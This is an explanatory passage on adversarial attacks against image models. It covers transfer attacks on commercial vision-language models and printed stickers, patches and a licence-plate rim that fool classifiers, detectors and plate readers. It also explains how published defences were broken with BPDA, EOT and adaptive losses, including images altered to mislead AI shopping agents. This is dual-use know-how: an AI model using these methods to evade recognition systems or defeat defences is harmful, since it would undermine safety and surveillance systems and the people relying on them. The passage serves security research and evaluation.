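Vision-language models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 describe pictures and answer questions about them. Their owners keep the encoder private as well as everything after it, so an attacker has only public encoders to work with. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) used CLIP as a surrogate for such models. The attacker chooses a target picture $x_t$ and looks for a small change that makes the surrogate $f$ give the altered picture nearly the same features:

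$$\max_{\delta} \; \cos\big(f(x + \delta), \, f(x_t)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of features point in the same direction. This attack is the same as the encoder attack in the previous part, except that the attacker has to hope the hidden encoder responds like the public one.

At first, attacks built on surrogate models seldom fooled commercial models. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack, which uses several surrogates and compares random crops of the altered picture and the target picture instead of the whole pictures. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

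Zhao and colleagues then found a weakness in M-Attack. Its gradients at consecutive steps were almost unrelated, even where the crops overlapped heavily. Many encoders cut a picture into a fixed grid of tiles, and a shift of a few pixels changes what is in every tile. The improved version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of ten crops at each step, for the same reason that an attacker averages over surrogates. It also aims at both the target and a few pictures similar to it.

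To score such attacks, researchers ask the victim model to describe both the altered picture and the target picture. A language model then rates how similar the two descriptions are, from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues count 0.3 as a success. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), which introduces an attack called VISTA, uses the same threshold. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) requires more than 0.5 for its PRAF-Attack. This attack also matches the encoders' intermediate layers, and starts with a coarse version of the target picture before adding detail.

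All the results below use a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one for photographs.

| Victim model | Attack | Similarity threshold | Picture pairs | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | M-Attack-V2 | 0.3 | 100 | 96–100%, depending on reasoning effort | Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | VISTA, no queries | 0.3 | 100 | 93% | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | VISTA, no queries | 0.3 | 100 | 64% | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
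| GPT-5.4 | PRAF-Attack | 0.5 | 1,000 | 60.8% | Wang and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 | PRAF-Attack | 0.5 | 1,000 | 70.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude 4.7 | PRAF-Attack | 0.5 | 1,000 | 76.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | M-Attack-V2 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 53% | Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | M-Attack-V2 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 52% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | M-Attack-V2 | 0.3 | 1,000 | 88% | Zhao and colleagues |
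| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | M-Attack-V2 | 0.3 | 100 | 97% | Zhao and colleagues |

These are high rates for targeted attacks on models whose internals the attacker has never seen, and the attacks need little computing. PRAF-Attack takes under two minutes per picture on one graphics card. Still, "success" is loosely defined here. On a smaller set of 100 pairs, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 60% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, but the model's description matched all the keywords people had chosen for the target picture only 20% of the time. The automatic scoring seems sound, since people who checked 300 cases for Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy agreed with it on 93.7% of them.

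The choice of surrogates clearly affected the attack's success rate. M-Attack-V2 normally uses four versions of CLIP. When Zhao and colleagues added DINOv2 and a small vision-language model, the success rate on the 100 pairs rose from 60% to 73% against GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% against GPT-6.1 Sol.

The size of the change mattered even more. With changes limited to 8/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 44% of the time, and at 4/255 only 13%. Larger changes were also easier for people to see. Viewers who knew that some pictures had been altered picked out 42% of the altered ones at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255, and rarely suspected a clean one. GPT-o3, an older model that reasons about pictures step by step, sometimes detected an odd texture in the altered pictures, but its answer still described the attacker's target.

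Newer models are harder to fool in some families but not in others. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested an older transfer attack on two of OpenAI's smallest models, and its success rate fell from 69% on GPT-4.1 nano to 33% on GPT-5 nano. M-Attack-V2 also did much worse against GPT-6 Astra than against GPT-5. But its success rate against Anthropic's models rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, though a different model judged the later test.

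Comparisons between studies are less reliable than comparisons within one. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that the original M-Attack succeeded 9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wang and colleagues report 44% against a model they call Claude 4.6, even though they used the stricter threshold. The two groups may have tested different models of that generation, but the gap is large enough to make any single percentage doubtful.

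VISTA also directly measures how much queries add to transfer. It covers parts of the picture, records how a model's description changes, and concentrates the alterations where the description is most sensitive. One version uses the victim's own descriptions, which takes 121 queries per picture. The other uses descriptions from a public model, Qwen3-VL, and sends the victim no queries. Querying the victim raised success from 93% to 97% on GPT-5, from 81% to 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 64% to 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with only 100 pictures, differences of this size could be chance. Without guidance from either model, success on Claude fell to 19%. Knowing which parts of the picture affect the description therefore helped the attacker a great deal, and a public model could provide nearly all of that benefit.

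## Can a physical object fool a classifier through a camera?

The attacks described so far give the classifier an exact list of pixel values. Someone who wants to fool a roadside camera can only alter an object in front of it, and the pixel values also depend on the camera, the light and the viewing angle. Researchers have still fooled classifiers with printed pages, glasses, stickers and a plastic turtle. The success rates of these attacks tend to drop, often steeply, as the test gets closer to a real product in use.

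### From the object to the pixels

A calculated pattern changes several times on its way to the classifier. The printer can't make every colour and gets others slightly wrong. Distance shrinks the pattern and blurs its fine detail, and a change of angle skews it. Halving the light turns a pixel value of 200 into about 100, whereas a digital attack usually changes each value by at most 8. The camera then adds noise and often compresses the picture. The attacker also can't control the background, but can make much larger changes than in a digital attack because a sticker doesn't have to be invisible.

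Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, measured how much of an ordinary attack's effect remains after the images are printed and photographed. They used the weights of Inception v3 to alter photographs, printed them on an office printer, and photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light. Software then cropped each picture from the photo and passed it to the classifier. The table shows the results for a budget of 16/255.

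| Attack | Right before printing | Right after printing and photographing | Successful attacks undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Repeated steps away from the right label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The classifier got 71% to 80% of unaltered pictures right after the same treatment. The attack that nearly always worked on the computer worked least often on printed pictures. Kurakin and colleagues think repeated steps produce subtler patterns, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. In separate tests on the computer, changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM examples. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of those made with repeated steps.

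An attacker can sometimes improve the odds by choosing which pictures to print. When the researchers kept only pictures on which FGSM had caused a confident mistake, 5.1% were classified correctly after being printed and photographed. But for the method that takes repeated steps away from the right label, the same selection raised the share of attacks undone from 40.4% to 60.0%. The classifier's high confidence on the digital images seems to have come partly from details that were lost in the photographs.

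### Expectation over transformation

Kurakin and colleagues made no allowance for the camera when they calculated their changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included it in the calculation, using a method they called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker looks for a pattern that works well on average over many simulated views:

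$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y^* \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda \, d\big(t(x'), t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the range of conditions the attacker expects, and $t$ is one condition drawn from it, such as "turned 20 degrees, slightly dark, with some noise". The classifier receives $t(x')$, the altered object as it appears under that condition. The first term is the log-probability of the attacker's chosen label $y^*$. The second term penalises the visible difference $d$ from the original object, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty.

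The attacker can't average over every possible condition, so at each step a program draws a batch of random conditions, calculates the gradient for each, and moves the pattern along the average gradient. This requires a gradient for the pattern on the object, not only for the pixels in the camera. Shrinking, rotating or darkening a picture $x'$ can be written as $t(x') = Ax' + b$, so multiplying the gradient at the pixels by $A^\top$ gives the gradient for the pattern. The same form works for a three-dimensional object, because each pixel in a simple rendering is a weighted sum of the colors at points on the object's surface.

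To see what the averaging does, suppose a classifier's score for the attacker's label has weights 2, −3, 2 and 1 on a row of four pixels. The attacker prints a strip of four cells, each raising or lowering one pixel by 1. The camera may shift by one pixel, which moves the cells one place to the right, with the last cell wrapping round to the start.

| Strip | Change in score, no shift | Change in score, shifted by one pixel |
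|---|---|---|
| +, −, +, + (best with no shift) | +8 | −2 |
| −, −, +, + (best on average) | +4 | +4 |

The second strip has half the first one's effect when nothing moves, but it works in both positions. It is also coarser, with two dark cells beside two light ones.

To test EOT on a solid object, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern optimised for the label "rifle". The optimisation allowed for any rotation, light between half and double the normal level, and errors in the printed colours. Inception v3 labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and gave another wrong label in 16. A baseball optimised for "espresso" got that label in 59 photographs and the right one in 10.

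EOT gives no guarantee outside the chosen range of conditions, and covering a wider range requires a more visible change to the object. The turtle's range was wide for angle and light but narrow for distance, with the farthest simulated camera only 1.2 times as far away as the nearest.

### Glasses, stickers and stop signs

Face recognition was an early target because people stand close to the camera and look straight at it. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues designed glasses that made a face-recognition model mistake the wearer for someone else or fail to recognise them. They printed the front of the frames on glossy paper with an ordinary inkjet printer and stuck it to real frames. The printed area covered about 6.5% of the face image, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020).

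The researchers optimised the colours over a set of photographs, so that small head movements would matter less, and favoured smooth patterns over abrupt ones. They also penalised colours that the printer couldn't make, using a non-printability score:

$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{\hat{p}} \prod_{p'} |\hat{p} - p'|$$

The sum runs over the colours $\hat{p}$ in the pattern and the product over the printable colours $p'$. A colour that exactly matches a printable one adds zero to the score, and a colour far from all of them adds a lot. Many later studies adopted this score.

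The glasses had to suit a particular face. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made a sticker that works in any scene. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that an attacker optimises to mislead a model wherever it appears in the picture. Brown and colleagues extended EOT by also averaging over background pictures $x$ and positions $l$:

$$\max_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{x, t, l}\Big[\log P\big(y^* \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\Big]$$

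The function $A$ applies the transformation $t$ to the patch $p$ and pastes the result into the picture at position $l$. In one demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put a sticker of the patch next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. A picture of a real toaster was much less effective at producing that label. The printed patch also fooled a phone app that the researchers hadn't designed it for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

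Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier must give the whole picture one label, so it learns during training to pick out the most conspicuous thing. They expected an object detector, which labels each object separately, to report a toaster and still find the banana. Hiding an object from a detector therefore takes a different calculation, aimed at lowering the detector's score for the object itself.

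Fooling a classifier with a road sign is harder than with an object on a tabletop because a car passes the sign at changing distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it "Speed Limit 45". Their method, RP2, resembles EOT but also uses real photographs of the sign, because simulated conditions may miss physical effects. A mask confines the changes to areas where they can pass for graffiti.

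The stickers worked at all 15 combinations of distance and angle that the researchers tried, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They also worked in 84.8% of the video frames sampled from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour. But the researchers had built the classifier themselves, it recognised only 17 kinds of sign, and they cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With a partly random crop, the success rate fell to 70%.

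A car has to detect a sign before it can classify it, so an attack that fools only a classifier may not fool the car. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection. Eykholt and colleagues accepted that their stickers targeted only classifiers, and soon extended RP2 to fool a YOLO detector.

### A printed rim for licence plates

*Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (Kalidasu and Ganapathy, 2026) is the most complete recent test of a printed attack. It examines what an attacker with little money or expertise could do to a licence-plate reader after getting hold of its weights. The attack, SPAR, is a printed border that sits behind the plate and leaves the whole plate visible. Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue from the wording of the law and from court decisions that the border is legal in Texas.

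SPAR attacks fast-alpr, an open-source license plate reader with two stages. A YOLO detector finds the plate and draws a box around it, then a second network reads the characters inside the box. SPAR targets both stages, whereas earlier attacks on plate readers targeted only one.

1. The researchers took 300 photographs of one car by day and night, and marked the corners of the plate in each. They used 240 for training and kept 60 to check progress.
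2. A program pasted the rim into each photograph, matched its perspective to the plate's, and varied its brightness at random.
3. Both stages of fast-alpr processed the picture, and the program calculated a combined loss.
4. The gradient of that loss showed how to change the rim's colours. The program went through the training photographs 100 times.

The combined loss is

$$L = \frac{L_{\text{detect}} + L_{\text{read}}}{2} + 2.5 \, L_{\text{smooth}}, \qquad L_{\text{detect}} = -\frac{\text{overlap}}{\text{confidence}}$$

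The overlap measures how closely the detector's box matches the full area of the rim. Lowering $L_{\text{detect}}$ makes the detector less confident and stretches its box, so the picture passed to the reading stage includes the rim. $L_{\text{read}}$ falls as the reader's output approaches a text the attacker chose. $L_{\text{smooth}}$ is the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels, known as total variation, and lowering it favours large shapes over fine speckle.

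Kalidasu and Ganapathy made two rims, one for disruption and one for impersonation. For disruption, they targeted a random text, but any wrong reading, or no reading, was enough. For impersonation, they targeted a number that differed from the real plate in two characters. Printing cost about $50, and the whole attack cost less than $100, excluding the tests.

ChatGPT 5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet wrote all the code from high-level instructions. The models also suggested the perspective matching and the smoothness term, which proved essential. Without the smoothness term, the disruption rim allowed nearly twice as many correct readings on the computer, and impersonation almost never worked. The finished rims contain large letter-like shapes, which the researchers think exploit the features the network uses to read real characters.

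#### Printed results and digital results

The researchers photographed the car from up to 50 feet away and up to 20 feet to either side, in four kinds of light. They also filmed it from a drone in full sun. For comparison, they pasted the same rims digitally into photographs of the car without a rim.

| Result | Pasted in digitally | Printed, all conditions | Printed, best light |
|---|---|---|---|
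| Disruption rim: fall in correct readings | 72.5% | 49.2% | 60.0% (full sun) |
| Impersonation rim: chosen number read | 15.9% | 13.8% | 17.8% (dusk) |

The abstract reports a 60% drop in accuracy and 18% impersonation together. These are the best figures for each, but they come from different rims in different light, so a driver could not have had both at once. The disruption rim lost about a third of its effect when printed. The impersonation rim lost less, but its effect was smaller to begin with.

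Angle had little effect on how well the rims worked over the range tested. Distance mattered a lot, but mostly because fast-alpr reads distant plates badly. The researchers had optimised the rims for its small detector, but that detector missed distant plates so often, even without a rim, that they switched to a larger version for the ground-level tests. In full sun, the disruption rim lowered the small detector's confidence by 31.2% and the larger one's by 22.0%, so some of the effect carried over to a related model.

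The attack failed at night with a camera flash. Licence plates reflect light straight back towards its source, so the plate shone far brighter than the paper rim. The disruption rim increased correct plate readings by 35%. Kalidasu and Ganapathy suggest that the detector had difficulty locating the plate in the dark, and that the rim, designed to attract the detector's box, made the plate easier to locate. They didn't test infrared cameras.

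The 60% figure is also a relative fall, measured over single pictures. After a 60% fall, a system that normally reads 80 plates in 100 correctly would still read 32. If a camera took five independent pictures of a car, each with a 32% chance of being read correctly, it would get at least one correct reading 85% of the time. Pictures of the same car from similar positions are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, and the system would still have to choose between conflicting readings. Even so, the stolen Flock camera described earlier took about 32 pictures per vehicle, so single-picture results are a poor guide to whether a car escapes notice.

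SPAR shows that two people with AI assistants and a copy of a plate reader's weights can make the reader much less reliable in daylight. The researchers designed it for one plate, one car and one open-source system, and deliberately didn't try it on commercial readers.

### Published attacks on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), researchers at two American universities, tested published attacks on cars that people can buy. They presented their results in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* at the security conference NDSS in 2025. They borrowed or rented four recent models from leading brands. They don't disclose which four, but the candidates are a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra, a Mazda CX-30 and a Hyundai Tucson.

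The team tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs using three sticker attacks, RP2 and the later SIB and FTE. The cars' software is secret, so the team computed each attack on two public detectors, used as surrogates, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. Not every car recognises both signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. The team tested each combination in three drives on the roof of a car park in bright sun.

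Two of the 30 combinations worked, and both worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, attacks transferred between research models 51.6% of the time on average. Those papers' figures did not predict which attacks would work here. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognised the speed-limit sign under every attack.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a car |
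|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The FTE paper had reported fooling a commercial car but did not say which model of car. None of the three groups had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. On research models, the rebuilt attacks matched the published success rates fairly well, so errors in rebuilding them are unlikely to explain the failures.

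One possible explanation is that cars remember signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If the chance of success is $x$ at each of $m$ independent moments, the overall chances are

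$$\text{hiding a real sign: } x^m, \qquad \text{making a false sign appear: } 1 - (1-x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, hiding works 3% of the time and a false sign appears 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to white-box attacks on research detectors, using printed signs outdoors. Accounting for memory lowered the average success rate over all distances from 56.8% to 6.6% for RP2, from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB, and from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE. So an attack that often succeeds on single frames may seldom hide a sign from a car, even when the attacker has the weights.

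Those figures may understate the attacker's chances, because a sticker that works at 20 metres will often work at 18 metres too. Memory also can't fully explain why attacks failed on real cars, since the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that was fooled does remember stop signs. Much of the rest is probably because the attackers didn't know the cars' models.

The test drives were also slower than normal traffic. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour. The slower car has many more chances to detect the sign, so hiding attacks might work better at normal traffic speeds.

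Other attacks may work better. The team didn't test false signs on the cars, although their formula implies better results for them. SIB's false-sign attack reached 64.2% when transferred between research models, compared with 12.4% for its hiding attack. The team also didn't test attacks that make a car misread one sign as another. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs made without access to a commercial car's model had consistently fooled its sign recognition on the road. That result comes from a single system from 2019 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about the cars of 2023 and 2024.

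### Patches seen from the air

Aircraft and satellites photograph vehicles from much further away, so a patch on the ground covers few pixels. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), the first studies of patches for aerial images only added them digitally. The paper considers printed patches for hiding cars and assumes the attacker has the detector's weights.

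The clearest negative result comes from *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), by a team mostly at RAND. They placed printed patches in the California desert while a drone filmed a Jeep driving around, mostly from a height of 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had calculated the patches using the weights of four detectors and included random rotation, scaling and brightness, as EOT recommends, but the printed patches were "entirely ineffective".

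The team offers this as a warning that demonstrations at close range may overstate the danger. It is weaker evidence that such attacks can't work, because the researchers had calculated the patches using existing aerial and satellite pictures that looked rather different from the desert. An attacker who could photograph the site in advance might do better. The detectors weren't tuned to the site either, and glare and dust made the Jeep harder to detect even without a patch. The team also judged some of the results by eye and didn't vary the conditions systematically.

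Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, had more success. They used the weights of a YOLOv3 detector they had tuned to find cars from above. Their loss combined the detector's highest objectness score (its confidence that an object is present) with the non-printability score and a smoothness term. They compared a 119 by 84 centimetre poster on the car's roof with strips 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide on the ground around the car.

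In simulation, three strips around the car worked best, lowering the objectness score by an average of 85.51%. In photographs of printed patches, the roof poster worked best, with a score ratio between 0.197 and 0.343, where a lower ratio means a more effective attack. Woo and Lee attribute the reversal to the poster being more consistently visible. Simulating fog and other weather while calculating the patch didn't reliably help, and sometimes made the patch worse.

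Whether a lower score hides the car depends on the system's threshold for reporting objects. If a detector gives a car without the patch a score of 0.9, and the patch multiplies that score by 0.197 to 0.343, the result is between 0.18 and 0.31. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the car. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would let the system report it, but it would also raise more false alarms.

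Neither group photographed a patch from a satellite. One of the collections that Hartnett and colleagues used contains satellite pictures in which each pixel covers 30 by 30 centimetres. At that resolution, Woo and Lee's roof poster would take up about 4 by 3 pixels, and their ground strips would be narrower than one pixel.

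## Does keeping the model or its defences secret help?

A developer can try to keep attackers from using a classifier's gradients by hiding the weights, or by building the classifier so that its gradients are useless even to someone who has the weights. Hiding the weights makes attacks harder. When researchers tried published sticker attacks on commercial cars without access to the cars' software, 28 of 30 combinations failed. Making the gradients useless protects much less. Most published defences that relied on it failed once an attacker changed the calculation, because the pictures that fooled the classifier still existed.

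### How a defence can mask its gradients

A defence masks its gradients if following them no longer leads to adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues warn in their 2019 guide that masking may stop a gradient attack without reducing the number of changes that would fool the classifier.

The best-known early case is defensive distillation. The developer trains one network, records the probabilities it gives for each training picture, and trains a second network of the same size on those probabilities instead of the plain labels. Both networks divide their logits by a number $T$, called the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities:

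$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}}$$

The developer sets $T$ to a high value such as 100 during training and to 1 afterwards. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that this reduced an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

The second network's logits are divided by 100 during training, so it learns to make them about 100 times larger to still produce confident probabilities. The logits stay large when the developer stops dividing. Their total size averaged 482 in a distilled network and 5.8 in an ordinary one. In the second section's example, the right label led by 14 points and the slope of the ordinary loss was about a millionth. If that lead grows to 1,400, the slope has more than 600 zeros after the decimal point. The 32-bit numbers in common use can't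 represent a value that small, so the computer stores zero and the attack has no slope to follow.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by 100 again before computing the gradient. With two other small changes, their attack made the distilled network give the attacker's chosen label for 96.4% of digits, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network. Their later attack, which uses the margin loss and so avoids softmax, succeeded every time. They also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found no effect on how much the attack had to change a digit, so the high temperature had only made the older attacks fail.

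### Three ways round a masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues identified three causes of masked gradients and found a way round each. A defence may include a step with no usable gradient, use random numbers, or repeat a calculation so many times that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit.

Rounding is a simple example of a step with no usable slope. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. A pixel at 0.47 becomes 0.5, and so does one at 0.48, so the measured slope is zero. But the output of the rounding step stays close to its input, and an attacker can pretend on the backward pass that the step isn't there. If $g$ is the rounding step and $f$ the classifier behind it, the attacker uses

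$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla f \ \text{evaluated at} \ g(x)$$

The forward pass still includes the real rounding, so the attacker always sees the defended classifier's true answer. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It also works on JPEG compression and on programs that clean up a picture before classification. If the step's output isn't close to its input, the attacker uses another smooth function that approximates the step.

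Attackers can get around a defence that uses random numbers by averaging over them. If a classifier randomly resizes each picture, the gradient for one resizing may be wrong for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random resizings at every step. This is the expectation over transformation (EOT) method described earlier for printed objects. Ten random draws per step were enough against one defence that randomly switched off parts of the network.

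Some defences clean a picture through repeated calculations, such as adjusting it step by step until it looks natural. The attacker can write the picture as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is a smooth function whose outputs the cleaning program leaves unchanged, and then search over $z$ while ignoring the cleaning program.

Some defences need a better loss as well. One defence, called "The Odds are Odd", adds noise to a picture and rejects it if the logits shift by an unusual amount. Ordinary PGD produces pictures on which the classifier is unusually confident, and the Carlini–Wagner attack produces pictures unusually close to the boundary between labels. Both kinds stand out. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, instead picked a normal photograph $x_t$ of another category and copied its logits:

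$$\min_{x'} \|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The defence's developers had reported catching 71.4% of attacks. It caught 17% of the researchers' attacks in one version and 10% in another. After the researchers also averaged over the noise, it caught none, and every altered picture still fooled the classifier.

### The record of broken defences

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods meant to detect and reject adversarial examples. They considered three attackers. One doesn't know that a detector exists, one knows everything about it, and one knows how the developer trained it but doesn't have the trained detector or its exact training data.

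Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Against a fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple pictures such as handwritten digits. Testing on digits had made the methods look better than they were. Two similar detectors caught about 98% of uninformed attacks on digits, but reaching a 70% detection rate on CIFAR-10 meant rejecting 40% of normal photographs.

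Carlini and Wagner report that the third attacker, the one most relevant to secrecy, could also break the detectors by attacking a surrogate detector trained on different pictures.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine had claimed robustness against an attacker with full access. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen newer defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences. By then, nearly all developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. All thirteen defences were still much weaker than reported.

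The table gives some of the results. Except where it says otherwise, the pictures are from CIFAR-10 and the budget is about 8/255.

| Defence | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy under a stronger adaptive attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding each pixel as a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
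| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| JPEG compression, patching and similar steps (ImageNet, L2 budget) | over 60% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Moving the picture towards a more natural one (PixelDefend) | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Keeping only the largest values in each layer, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
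| Mixing the picture with random others | about 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Dropping and rebuilding pixels (ME-Net) | 35% | 15% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The mixing defence contributed almost nothing, because the network it started from already had 42.5% robust accuracy. Other defences lowered robust accuracy. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples computed against it, gave 47% by itself in Athalye and colleagues' tests, but only 30% when combined with the pixel code. The developers had trained the combined version on examples from a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

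The developers of the defence in the sixth row deliberately destroyed the gradient. Each layer keeps its largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can alter which values survive and make the loss jump. Tramèr and colleagues found that the loss was almost flat between jumps, so the gradient at any single point couldn't be used to predict the next jump. They averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the picture at each of 100 steps, and the average pointed towards adversarial examples. The developers had tested the defence with transfer attacks, but even the best of these usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

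A defence's own results can show some signs of masking. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, but the developers' full-access attack left the pixel-code defence with 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples from another model reduced it to 67%. Athalye and colleagues also tell evaluators to be suspicious if a one-step attack works better than a many-step attack, if random changes succeed where grad-based attacks fail, or if an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures.

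These surveys don't cover a random sample of defences. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrate different ideas, though they report on every one they chose. They also say some of the broken defence techniques may have merit in another form. Still, developers who wanted their defences to work had tested them in good faith and missed attacks that needed only existing techniques.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

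In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" that looked more promising than most. It makes several copies of the picture at different resolutions and adds noise to each. Small classifiers attached to several layers of the network then score the labels. A rule called CrossMax adjusts the scores so that no single layer or label dominates, then takes the third-highest score for each label.

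When an attacker started from a blank picture and changed it without limit to make the network classify it as a cat, cat-like shapes appeared. Robust networks often behave this way, and the shapes also suggested that gradient attacks were working properly.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked the developers' own attack. They altered the network's final layer so that every test picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and ran the attack again. It found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support the developers' claim. They then built a stronger attack in stages and, with a budget of 8/255, tried it on 100 test pictures from CIFAR-10 and 100 from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories.

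| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD computed on a copy that averages the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging over the defence's random numbers | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging, more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

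Removing CrossMax while calculating the adversarial images strengthened the attack on CIFAR-10 more than any other single change. This is similar to BPDA, except that the attacker replaces the obstructive component on the forward pass as well as the backward pass, then uses the resulting images against the real defence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that gradients that look meaningful to a person are not evidence of robustness.

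The first attack by Zhang and colleagues had a serious error. Each stage limited its changes relative to the previous stage's output instead of the original picture, so the final changes could be ten times larger than the rules allowed. Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues then corrected the attack and published the figures above. They now recommend saving the altered pictures to disk and checking them with a separate program.

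Defences of this kind still appear in research. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tested several on pictures of web-shop pages that an attacker had altered to mislead an AI agent. Against an attacker who didn't know about the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. An attacker who used BPDA against the compression and averaging against the noise reduced accuracy to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 examples, but the drops are much larger than the margins of error.

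### Can AI agents break defences?

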